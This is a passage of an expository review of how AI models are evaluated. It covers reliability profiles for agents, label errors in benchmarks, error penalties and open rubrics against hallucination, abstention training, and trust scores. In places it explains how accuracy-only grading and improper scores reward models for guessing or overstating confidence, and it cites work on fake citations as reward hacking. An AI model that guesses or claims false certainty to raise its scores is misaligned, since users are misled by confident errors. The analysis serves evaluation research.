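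Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the team set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero. Most of the remaining variation came from technical causes such as rounding differences on busy servers. Users often run agents at higher temperatures, so the results may overstate the consistency they would see.

The team then changed the conditions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reworded each instruction in five ways, with abbreviations and small mistakes to imitate how people type. Software made 20% of tool calls fail, at least temporarily, and in other runs renamed data fields and changed date formats. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also read the transcripts and judged whether the agent had broken rules, for example by opening an account without checking the customer's identity. The safety results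 therefore depend on one model's judgement of another. The team chose its measures before running the experiments, so it could not select the ones that showed slow progress.

### What the study found

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Across the 15 agents, combined accuracy on the two benchmarks ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability ranged from 0.69 to 0.87.

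These two ranges are hard to compare because an agent that fails nearly everything can still score well on consistency, so even the weakest agents started high and had less room to improve. The individual measures are more informative than the gap between the two trends.

Two of the tracker's entries, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* and Princeton's *GPT-5.2*, allow a comparison of a small model from March 2024 with a much stronger one from December 2025. On τ-bench they scored:

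| Measure on τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Consistency in the order of actions | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Compliance with rules | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Safety | 0.55 | 0.97 |

Consistency was among the areas that improved least. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs. Consistency also depends on the type of task. Princeton's *Agent* entry for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, where the web offers many more routes to an answer.

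The study also reports that agents choose similar actions from run to run but perform them in a different order. Scores for the mix of actions range from 0.77 to 0.90, and scores for their order from 0.58 to 0.78. Some of this difference follows from the definitions, because two runs with different mixes of actions must also have different sequences. An agent's score for order therefore cannot exceed its score for mix.

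In tests of robustness, most agents coped well with tool faults and new data formats, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Their scores for rewording range from 0.76 to 0.96. At 0.76, an agent with 60% accuracy on the original instructions drops to about 46%. Rewording may have done more harm than tool faults because the faults were mild. In the published pseudocode, 20% of calls fail at first, and the software retries each of these up to three times before reporting an error, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. An error therefore reaches the agent on only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The near-perfect scores for tool faults are thus weak evidence of how agents would handle a serious outage, and Rabanser and colleagues call for harsher tests.

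Calibration clearly improved. Early models often reported high confidence on tasks they had failed, while the confidence of recent models, especially Anthropic's, is closer to their actual success rates. But calibration can improve without an agent getting better at judging its own work. Nearly all the agents were overconfident on τ-bench. If Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.2 were overconfident at every confidence level, the figures in the table imply that both had an average confidence of about 88%, and that GPT-5.2 was better calibrated because it succeeded more often. Accuracy does not explain every difference in calibration, though. Princeton's *Benchmark* entry for GAIA includes two agents with similar accuracies, 33.2% and 31.8%, but calibration scores of 0.81 and 0.61.

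Discrimination is the more useful property for someone deciding which results to check. It generally improved on τ-bench, but it stagnated on GAIA and got worse in some of the newest models. Even on τ-bench, for most agents, setting aside low-confidence results raised accuracy no more than setting aside results at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

Agents also became much better at following rules. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its airline tasks, while GPT-5.2 did so in 5%. The average severity of a violation hardly changed (0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.63 for GPT-5.2), so the gain in safety came from fewer violations. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation across all the models.

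The best argument for publishing a profile is that agents with nearly equal accuracy can differ in ways a buyer would care about. Three agents have combined accuracies of 79.0%, 79.1% and 80.0%, but their discrimination scores are 0.66, 0.65 and 0.54, the last of which is close to guessing. On GAIA, one agent completes 33.2% of the tasks and another 34.4%, but when tools failed, the first lost 38% of its accuracy and the second lost none. Smaller differences deserve less weight, especially on τ-bench, where each of the 26 tasks accounts for almost four percentage points.

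### Objections to the profile

An agent that always fails has perfect outcome consistency. Claude 3 Haiku came close to this on GAIA, where it completed 12.9% of tasks and scored 0.84 for outcome consistency. Three agents with accuracies between 68% and 79% had the same consistency score, and GPT-5.5 scored only 0.60. Rabanser and colleagues intended the measure to separate how often an agent fails from how it fails. An agent that fails the same tasks every time is easier to debug and work around. But readers need the accuracy score to interpret the consistency score. Pass^k gives an agent that always fails a score of zero, but it combines accuracy and consistency, so a low score may mean that the agent is inconsistent or inaccurate.

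A related objection is that reliability becomes redundant once a model is good enough. An agent that always succeeds is consistent by definition, and it can be perfectly calibrated by claiming certainty every time. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true of a perfect agent, but reply that today's agents are far from perfect and that researchers keep introducing harder benchmarks.

Outcome consistency quickly becomes redundant with accuracy as an agent's success rate, *a*, approaches 1, because consistency cannot be lower than (2*a* − 1)². It equals that minimum when every task has the same chance of success.

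| Success rate | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

Outcome consistency can vary across almost its whole range among agents with 60% accuracy, but hardly at all among agents with 99%. Low accuracy restricts the score too. Claude 3 Haiku, with a success rate of 12.9%, could not have scored below 0.55. Outcome consistency is therefore only roughly independent of capability, and only for agents in the middle of the accuracy range, although the study describes its dimensions as independent. Robustness remains informative at higher accuracy, because an agent with 99% accuracy on the original instructions can still do badly when someone rewords them.

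In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues consider whether users might tolerate the last 1% of errors, even unpredictable ones. For unsupervised agents whose mistakes have serious consequences, they think reliability will stop being an issue only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, a range based on their judgement rather than their experiments. An airline agent that handles 10,000 requests a day would make 100 mistakes a day at 99% accuracy and ten at 99.9%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that range. They also concede that reliability may not be improving slowly in absolute terms, even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through the results in their draft would have reached perfect reliability in about three years, but they expect the curve to flatten because getting from 90% to 99% may be about as hard as getting from 99%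 to 99.9%.

Some of the reliability measures are undesirable for some purposes. A brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time is consistent but useless, and an agent that tries different routes may recover better from obstacles. Reliability also matters less when a person checks the output, which helps explain why programmers adopted coding assistants despite their mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can drop or reweight measures to suit their needs. This works for a company choosing an agent for its own use, but a developer announcing an agent could choose the measures after seeing the results, which would bring back the selective reporting that defenders of accuracy worry about. Requiring developers to publish every measure would let readers choose which ones to consider.

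### Benchmarks without label errors

Reliability would be redundant if models were close enough to perfect, but judging whether they are depends partly on the quality of the tests. When models reach about 95% on a benchmark, researchers often treat the remaining errors as mistakes in the answer key and move on to a harder benchmark. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, using samples from fifteen older benchmarks of arithmetic, logic, reading, common sense and similar skills. They gave the questions to several leading models, and people then inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, correcting faulty answers and removing questions that were ambiguous or impossible. One arithmetic problem, for example, described ten cattle stalls but then divided cows among twenty.

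Many of the models' apparent mistakes came from faulty benchmark questions and answers. In SVAMP, a set of 300 simple word problems, removing 27 problems and correcting the answers to three more reduced the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3. Faulty questions and answers accounted for more than half of the models' errors on eight of the fourteen benchmarks that allowed this comparison.

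All 24 model versions, current in January 2025, still made at least one mistake on 274 cleaned primary-school maths problems. Average error rates across the text benchmarks ranged from 0.75% to 11.1%, and more capable models were generally more reliable. Some failures followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that a school trip needed 737 buses, then rounded up to 738, although 737 was already a whole number. It made this mistake 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

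These models are now old, but the leading models that Kelly and colleagues tested in 2026 still got some easy questions wrong.

Vendrow and colleagues use "reliability" to mean getting clear questions right always or nearly always, which is simpler than a twelve-part profile. A defender of accuracy could accept their whole argument, since it calls for cleaner tests and closer attention to the last few errors without adding a new kind of measure. But a broader profile also needs clean tests. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 faulty airline tasks, accuracy and calibration both improved, the latter because agents that had confidently given the right answer no longer looked overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve. A wrong answer key can cause an agent to fail in the same way on every run, which does not lower its consistency.

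People checked only the questions that some model had failed, so cleaning could miss a bad question if every model gave the official answer. The cleaned benchmarks are also small, some with only 100 questions. A model that makes no mistakes on 100 questions could still have a true error rate of up to about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that a model is right at least 99.9% of the time, testers would need about 3,000 questions in a row without a mistake, all with correct answer keys.

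## The case for a headline score that penalises wrong answers

A reliability profile adds other numbers beside the accuracy ranking without changing it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such additions will achieve little while leaderboards still rank models by accuracy. They want the main benchmarks themselves to deduct points for wrong answers. Three of the four work at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech. Nature published their later article, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, in April 2026.

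A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

If a chatbot begins too many replies with "Certainly", developers can fix this by adding one test that counts the word, because dropping it doesn't lower the model's scores on other benchmarks. Guessing is harder to fix, because a model that stops guessing loses points on every benchmark that counts only right answers. Suppose one model says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, and another is identical except that it always guesses. The first will do better on a few hallucination tests and worse on the many that count only right answers. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), puts the number of these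 accuracy-based tests in the hundreds.

### Why guessing pays

Let *q* be the probability that a model's best answer is right. Under plain accuracy, a right answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. The expected score for answering is therefore *q*, so guessing is better than answering "I don't know" whenever *q* is above zero. A model with no information about people's birthdays has a *q* of 1/365. If it guesses 10,000 of them, it will get about 27 right and 9,973 wrong, and it will rank above a model that answered "I don't know" every time.

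Now suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points. Then

expected score for answering = *q* − *L*(1 − *q*) = (1 + *L*)*q* − *L*

Abstaining still earns 0, so answering pays only if

*q* > *L* ÷ (1 + *L*)

| Error penalty *L* | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

A penalty of 0.25 suits a multiple-choice test with five options, since a blind guess then scores zero on average. Partial credit for abstaining can also discourage guessing. If a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0.75 and a wrong answer scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%, just as with a penalty of 3.

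The rule is much older than language models. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow showed that a pattern-recognition machine should reject an input instead of classifying it when its best guess is too unlikely to be right. The threshold depends on how heavily errors and rejections are penalised. With the points used here, it is *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). Some exams have penalised wrong answers for the same reason, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

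Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucinations to pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, as well as to scoring. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting errors. Roughly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from pretraining can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain on these, but accuracy benchmarks give developers a reason not to teach this. Web search reduces the number of doubtful cases without changing the incentive, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing clear.

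### A ranking that a small penalty reverses

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released to test what models know. OpenAI's announcement uses it to compare two of the company's models. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%.

On accuracy alone, o4-mini is two points ahead. If each wrong answer is penalised by *L*, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores 0.22 − 0.26*L* and o4-mini scores 0.24 − 0.75*L*. These scores are equal when *L* is 0.02 ÷ 0.49, or about 0.04, and GPT-5-thinking-mini is ahead at any larger penalty. (The published percentages are rounded, so the crossing point could be from 0.02 to 0.06.) Only a user willing to accept about 25 more wrong answers for each additional right one should prefer o4-mini.

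| Error penalty | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.51 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.56 | −2.01 | 0 |

The example is good evidence that accuracy can conceal a large difference in errors. But the newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, was right on only 46% of the questions it answered, so with a penalty of one point per wrong answer, it would score lower than a program that replied "I don't know" to everything. The two models also differ in ways other than how readily they guess, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of guessing.

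### How popular benchmarks grade "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks to find out how common accuracy-style grading is. Eight came from two well-known leaderboards that combine several tests. The other two were the coding benchmark SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from dozens of fields. Nine of the ten give no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. The model is instructed to give 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a reply that contains a hallucination.

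One of the two leaderboards belongs to HELM, a Stanford project intended to keep calibration and other measures from being neglected. HELM contains hundreds of tests, and in some of them "I don't know" is the right answer. But few readers look at hundreds of results, and in June 2025 the first leaderboard listed on HELM's website summarised only five tests. WildBench was one of them, and the other four gave almost no credit for abstaining. This is the survey's best support for the claim that accuracy carries more weight than any other measure researchers publish with it.

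Humanity's Last Exam reports both accuracy and calibration error. But Kalai and colleagues argue that calibration error does not measure hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly while stating 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

The survey covers four leaderboards as they stood in mid-2025, and some newer benchmarks, such as AA-Omniscience, do deduct points for errors. The survey also does not show how much hallucination the grading causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for not abstaining, but do not separate them empirically. If inability to retrieve facts causes most of the errors, a new scoring rule will reduce hallucination less than they hope.

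### Stating the penalty in the question

Most earlier hallucination tests that penalised errors did not state the penalty in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues would state it in the question, which the Nature article calls an open rubric. At a penalty of 3, a wrong answer loses three points, a right one gains one and "I don't know" scores zero, so the instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% sure. At a penalty of 0, they would tell it to give its best guess.

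Ideally, the penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but that harm varies too much between uses for developers to agree on a figure. A penalty can be somewhat arbitrary, or even random, and still be fair to every model tested, as long as it is stated. When the penalty is hidden, a model that rarely guesses is at a disadvantage if the penalty is low, and one that often guesses is at a disadvantage if it is high, so no single model is best at every level unless it is always right. Stating the penalty lets one model be best at every level by adjusting how readily it answers, an ability Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. Testers can check for it by comparing right and wrong answers at several penalty levels, without asking the model for a numerical confidence.

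They also want to add open rubrics to established benchmarks rather than create new benchmarks. On SWE-bench, a model would then score higher for admitting that it has no reliable fix than for submitting one that fails.

The Nature article tests open rubrics on four leading models. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to OpenAI's published code, the experiment uses all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and varies the instructions about abstaining. A method that reduces errors lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 0.71 to 0.61 but raised its score under every open rubric. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. At a penalty of 3, losing ten right answers still raises the score if it also avoids at least four wrong ones.

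Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although it was instructed to answer only when it was more than 75% confident. If Gemini 3 Pro got 71% of the questions right under this rubric, it must have answered at least 95% of them, so it rarely abstained.

The experiment shows that accuracy can lead developers to reject a useful method. It cannot show how often this happens in mathematics or programming, because SimpleQA tests isolated facts, on which models make many errors.

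### Whether models act on a stated penalty

An open rubric tests both whether a model can tell its doubtful answers from its sound ones and whether it can follow an instruction about what to do with them. A low score could come from a failure at either. Users also rarely mention penalties when they ask a question, so a model might do well on open rubrics and still guess freely in ordinary use.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), by contrast, applies a penalty of 4 for wrong answers without including it in the prompt. It tests retrieval-augmented systems, which look up documents before they answer. The systems receive only the question and the retrieved text, so their scores reflect how often they abstain by default, which is closer to what a user experiences. But a penalty of 4 assumes that users want answers only above 80% confidence. A product designed for a different balance between wrong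 answers and abstentions will lose points even if its confidence estimates are accurate.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested whether 11 leading models respond to a stated penalty for wrong answers. They gave the models primary-school maths problems, medical exam questions and graduate-level science questions, and told them they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models could abstain and were asked to maximise their expected score. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Yet the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of their answers wrong, and raising the penalty made almost no difference. Models trained to reason at length, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better than the others.

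The problem is at least partly that models do not act on the doubt they can express. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested whether models adjust to different penalties without further training. According to the summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), abstention barely changed as the penalty rose, but scores improved when the researchers applied the threshold themselves to each model's stated confidence. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* also reviews work that is a little more encouraging. In one experiment with multiple-choice questions, leading models refused more often at higher penalties, though not in the way that would maximise their score. They chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. In another experiment, models responded far more to a reward for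 abstaining than to a penalty for errors. A rational test-taker would treat the two as equivalent ways of setting a threshold, so the difference suggests that the wording of a rubric can affect the ranking.

These results fit the diagnosis of Kalai and colleagues, since one would expect models trained to always give an answer to ignore a warning in the prompt. They also mean that open rubrics at first measure obedience to an unfamiliar instruction as much as honesty. The two should become easier to separate if developers train models to follow the instruction.

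Early attempts at such training failed, and He, He and colleagues (2026) found a likely reason in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. In the standard method, a model answers each question several times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and reinforces the answers that scored above average. Suppose half the answers are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the scores are 1 and −1, which have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the adjusted scores are also 1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, the scores are 1 and −9, which have an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5, so the adjusted scores are again 1 and −1. The size of the penalty affects training only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare.

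He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the points at high thresholds so that very large penalties would not dominate training. They then trained small open Qwen models. When they raised the threshold in the prompt from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. On competition mathematics, accuracy generally met or exceeded the threshold.

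Results on factual recall were much worse. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the larger model's accuracy on the questions it answered fell short of the threshold by an average of 37 percentage points. The shortfall would have been 45 points if every answer had been wrong. The model got only about 8% right when it had to answer every question, and larger models may do better. But the gap matters because isolated facts, such as birthdays, are the main example that Kalai and colleagues use. A model can learn to follow a stated penalty in mathematics and still be poor at telling which facts it knows.

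Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, regard such failures as inevitable. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, continues text in statistically plausible ways and has no representation of what it does not know. In their view, "I don't know" is just another continuation, and scoring can change how often it appears without making it appear in the right places. They propose an external program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks the answer if the check fails. In their experiments, this program prevented all false answers.

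That result is good evidence for external checks where someone has compiled the facts, but it provides little evidence about what training can achieve. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles with various error penalties. With moderate penalties, it learned to abstain on 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones. Even if this is only a learned pattern, the model abstained mostly where it was useful to do so. The weaker version of the objection still holds, because no scoring rule can give a model a fact or a signal of doubt that it lacks.

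### Which penalty to use

A medical service and a trivia app need different penalties, and the choice of penalty can change which model scores highest. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate versions of their puzzle model with penalties from 0 to 20, then scored each version under every penalty. The version trained without a penalty had the highest score, 0.84, when wrong answers weren't penalised, but it fell to −2.36 at a penalty of 20. A version trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.56 at that same penalty of 20. No version scored highest under every penalty. A single fixed headline penalty would therefore give developers a reason to tune their models to it, much as they now tune them to a penalty of zero.

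Open rubrics are meant to avoid this by having one model adapt to many penalties, but the evidence that a single model can do so is mixed. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model with varying penalties in the prompt, it responded only weakly and did not match the separate versions. A study by He and colleagues found a much clearer response, but in small models and with poor results on facts.

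A benchmark could avoid choosing a penalty by averaging over all thresholds. Let a right answer at threshold *t* earn 1 − *t* and a wrong one cost *t*, which leaves the decision rule unchanged. If a model answers whenever its confidence is at least *t*, then

average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 = ½ × (accuracy − Brier score)

He and colleagues prove an equivalent result. The average thus rewards a model for being right and, through a proper scoring rule, for reporting its confidence truthfully. But it gives every threshold equal weight, which is a judgement about how much errors matter.

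This leaves open what a model should do when nobody states a threshold. Kalai and colleagues suggest putting the threshold in the system message, which contains the instructions a company gives a model before users arrive. A hospital could then set a high threshold without relying on patients to mention one. For an ordinary chatbot, though, somebody has to choose the default. A benchmark could test that default by leaving the threshold out of some questions, but it would have to score them with a penalty that the model isn't told about.

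### What abstention costs

A model that abstains often may be of little use, and it may have to withhold many right answers to avoid its mistakes. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model with a discrimination score of 0.71 that gets 25% of questions wrong. To cut its error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. They found that published discrimination scores for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. At 0.85 the model would still have to withhold about 28%, and the loss becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above.

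Whether the loss of right answers is worthwhile depends on the penalty for wrong ones. Out of 100 questions, the simulated model goes from 75 right and 25 wrong to 36 right and no more than five wrong, which raises its score at any penalty of 2 or more. The change would hurt users who find a wrong answer merely annoying, but help those for whom one error undoes the benefit of several right answers. So the simulation is a strong argument against aiming for almost no errors in every use, but a weaker one against a headline score with a modest penalty.

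Training results suggest that the first reductions in error are much cheaper than the later ones. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on difficult competition mathematics:

| Error penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half the errors and lowered the share of right answers by one percentage point. Raising the penalty to 10 cut the error rate by another 3.5 points but lowered the share of right answers by about 25 points. On the logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 produced a model that abstained on everything. Such a model scores zero under an error penalty, so it would rank below any model that can identify some questions it is likely enough to get right. But it would rank near the top of a benchmark on which most models score below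 zero.

Yona and colleagues propose that models answer doubtful questions with a suitable hedge, as a doctor distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis, instead of either stating an answer flatly or abstaining. They would count only confident errors as hallucinations. A model that is right 60% of the time on some group of questions could then give those answers without presenting them as certain. They want the wording to match how likely the model is to give the same answer again, because users would learn nothing if every answer were hedged equally.

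This would preserve information that an abstention discards, but it is harder to score. Testers would need to judge how strong each hedge is and run each question many times to see how much the answers vary. A model that repeats the same false date in every run could state it with confidence and still meet the standard. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and expect that only better knowledge will fix them. The error penalty would count them as errors, but it has no category for a useful hedge. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" is a "false trichotomy", but defend it as a practical improvement on benchmarks that recognise only right and wrong.

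## The case for a single trust score

An error penalty treats all wrong answers alike, whether the model was nearly certain of them or guessing. In *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020) proposed scoring a model's confidence as well as its answers and summarising its trustworthiness in one number from 0 to 1. All three worked at both the University of Waterloo and DarwinAI, a company that advertised that it helped businesses "build AI they can trust" (DarwinAI, 2020), so they had a commercial interest in a way to measure trust.

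Wong and colleagues wanted a number that would help practitioners and regulators decide which models to deploy and certify. They wanted it to be something non-specialists could interpret and companies could easily recalculate as their data changed. Earlier methods mostly estimated the uncertainty of one prediction at a time, often as a range of probabilities, and many took no account of whether the prediction was right.

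The researchers who proposed a single trust score began by asking how much we trust someone who gives wrong answers with great confidence, or someone who gives right answers hesitantly. They assumed that trust falls in both cases, and cited psychology experiments in which participants learned how well other people had performed. The participants thought less of those who had been overconfident and avoided them as collaborators. These experiments measured trust as an attitude, so they are better evidence of how people react to a confident mistake than of what makes a model worth relying on.

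### From one answer to NetTrustScore

The basic unit is question-answer trust. If *p* is the model's confidence in its answer, then

question-answer trust = *p*ᵅ if the answer is right, and (1 − *p*)ᵝ if it is wrong

The exponents α and β adjust the reward and the penalty. Wong and colleagues set both to 1, so a right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.9, a wrong answer at 90% scores 0.1, and a wrong answer at 30% scores 0.7.

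Trust density is the distribution of these values for one category, such as "teapot". The trust spectrum gives the average for each category in turn:

trust in category *z* = sum of question-answer trust over the category's questions ÷ number of those questions

NetTrustScore then averages over the categories, weighting each by how often it occurs:

NetTrustScore = sum over categories of (probability of category *z*) × (trust in category *z*)

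If the weights match the test set, this is simply the average question-answer trust over all the questions.

The finer measures can show details that the single score omits. Two of the networks Wong and colleagues tested had almost the same average trust for "hammer", but one network's values clustered near 0 and 1 while the other's were mostly in the middle. The network with the best NetTrustScore gave some very untrustworthy answers for "screen". Wong and colleagues therefore recommend using NetTrustScore to find promising models and the other measures to examine them.

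### Four networks in the same order

Wong and colleagues tested four well-known image classifiers on 2,500 ImageNet photographs:

| Network | Accuracy | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | NetTrustScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V1 | 64.5% | 0.839 | 0.515 | 0.713 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 66.1% | 0.839 | 0.502 | 0.723 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.7% | 0.845 | 0.493 | 0.739 |
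| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 0.887 | 0.565 | 0.776 |

The last column follows from the other three. For ResNet-50,

0.756 × 0.887 + 0.244 × (1 − 0.565) ≈ 0.777

which matches the published 0.776 apart from rounding. The trust score ranks the four networks in the same order as accuracy does, so someone choosing between them would learn nothing new from the ranking.

ResNet-50 leads MobileNet-V2 by 6.9 points on accuracy but by only 3.7 on trust. Wong and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to ResNet-50's greater confidence in its wrong answers. But if both networks had MobileNet-V2's confidence levels, the trust gap would be even smaller, at 0.069 × (0.845 − 0.507), or 2.3 points, because a wrong answer still scores about 0.5. ResNet-50's extra confidence lowered its trust score by 1.8 points on wrong answers but raised it by 3.2 on right ones, for a net gain of 1.4 points.

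A follow-up, *A Quantitative Trust Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), introduced the trust matrix, a grid with a row for each correct category and a column for each category the model might choose. Each cell holds the average trust for that combination, so a developer can see which mistakes the model makes with high confidence. TechTalks' *How do you measure trust in deep learning?* (2020) describes a network that was very confident when it mistook a switch for a street sign but had little confidence when it mistook a water bottle for a laptop. The follow-up also reports separate scores for right and wrong answers. ResNet-50 scores better than MobileNet-V2 when the answer is right (0.887 against 0.845) and worse when it is wrong (0.435 against 0.507), a difference that the single score does not show.

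### Why claiming certainty pays

The default score gives models a reason to overstate their confidence. With both exponents at 1, it equals 1 minus the average distance between confidence and outcome, the improper measure from the earlier comparison of three classifiers. If *q* is the true probability that an answer is right, the expected trust for reporting confidence *p* is

*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) = (1 − *q*) + (2*q* − 1)*p*

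The expected score is a straight line in *p* that slopes upwards whenever *q* is above one half, so reporting 100% confidence then gives the highest expected score. Suppose each answer has a 75.6% chance of being right, which is ResNet-50's accuracy. A model that reports 75.6% confidence can expect a score of 0.756² + 0.244², or about 0.63. If it reports 100% instead, it can expect 0.756, which is its accuracy. Likewise, among the three classifiers, the one that always reported 99% would get a trust score of 0.892, while the one that correctly reported its chance of being right as 95% or 70% would get 0.840. These results follow from the formula alone.

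For an answer that is more likely wrong than right, the line slopes downwards, so the expected score is highest at zero confidence. The best strategy is therefore to round each confidence to 0 or 1. ResNet-50 could score above its accuracy because its confidence was lower on the images it got wrong. Claiming certainty on every image would have lowered its score from 0.776 to 0.756. But a developer with a well-calibrated model could raise its score by rounding the confidences after training, without changing its answers. A user could then no longer tell an answer with a 55% chance of being right from one with a 99% chance.

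For medical uses, where a wrong diagnosis can harm a patient, Wong and colleagues suggest raising β to penalise overconfidence more. This leaves the incentive in place. The expected score becomes

*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ᵝ

When β is above 1, this curve bends upwards, so its highest point is at one of the two ends. It equals *q* at full confidence and 1 − *q* at zero confidence, so claiming certainty scores best whenever *q* is above one half. In the example above, setting β to 2 leaves the score for claimed certainty at 0.756 but lowers the score for honest confidence from 0.63 to 0.59. The higher exponent mostly lowers the scores of wrong answers given with less confidence. A wrong answer at 50% confidence drops from 0.5 to 0.25, while one at 99% drops only from 0.01 to 0.0001.

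No other pair of positive exponents solves the problem. Honesty is optimal at every *q* only if α*q*ᵅ equals β(1 − *q*)ᵝ throughout. The first expression rises with *q* and the second falls, so they can be equal at no more than one value of *q*.

The Brier score has the opposite effect. A model with a 75.6% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.184 if it reports that probability and 0.244 if it reports certainty. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that such rules encourage forecasters to be honest. Wilson (2008) notes in *Another look at proper scoring rules for probability forecasts* that most scores in common use for probability forecasts are proper. The Brier score is also a single number, is as easy to compute as the trust score, and penalizes both confident mistakes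 and hesitant right answers. Wong and colleagues' reasons for a trust score are therefore equally good reasons to use the Brier score.

### A credit-card model that looks overconfident

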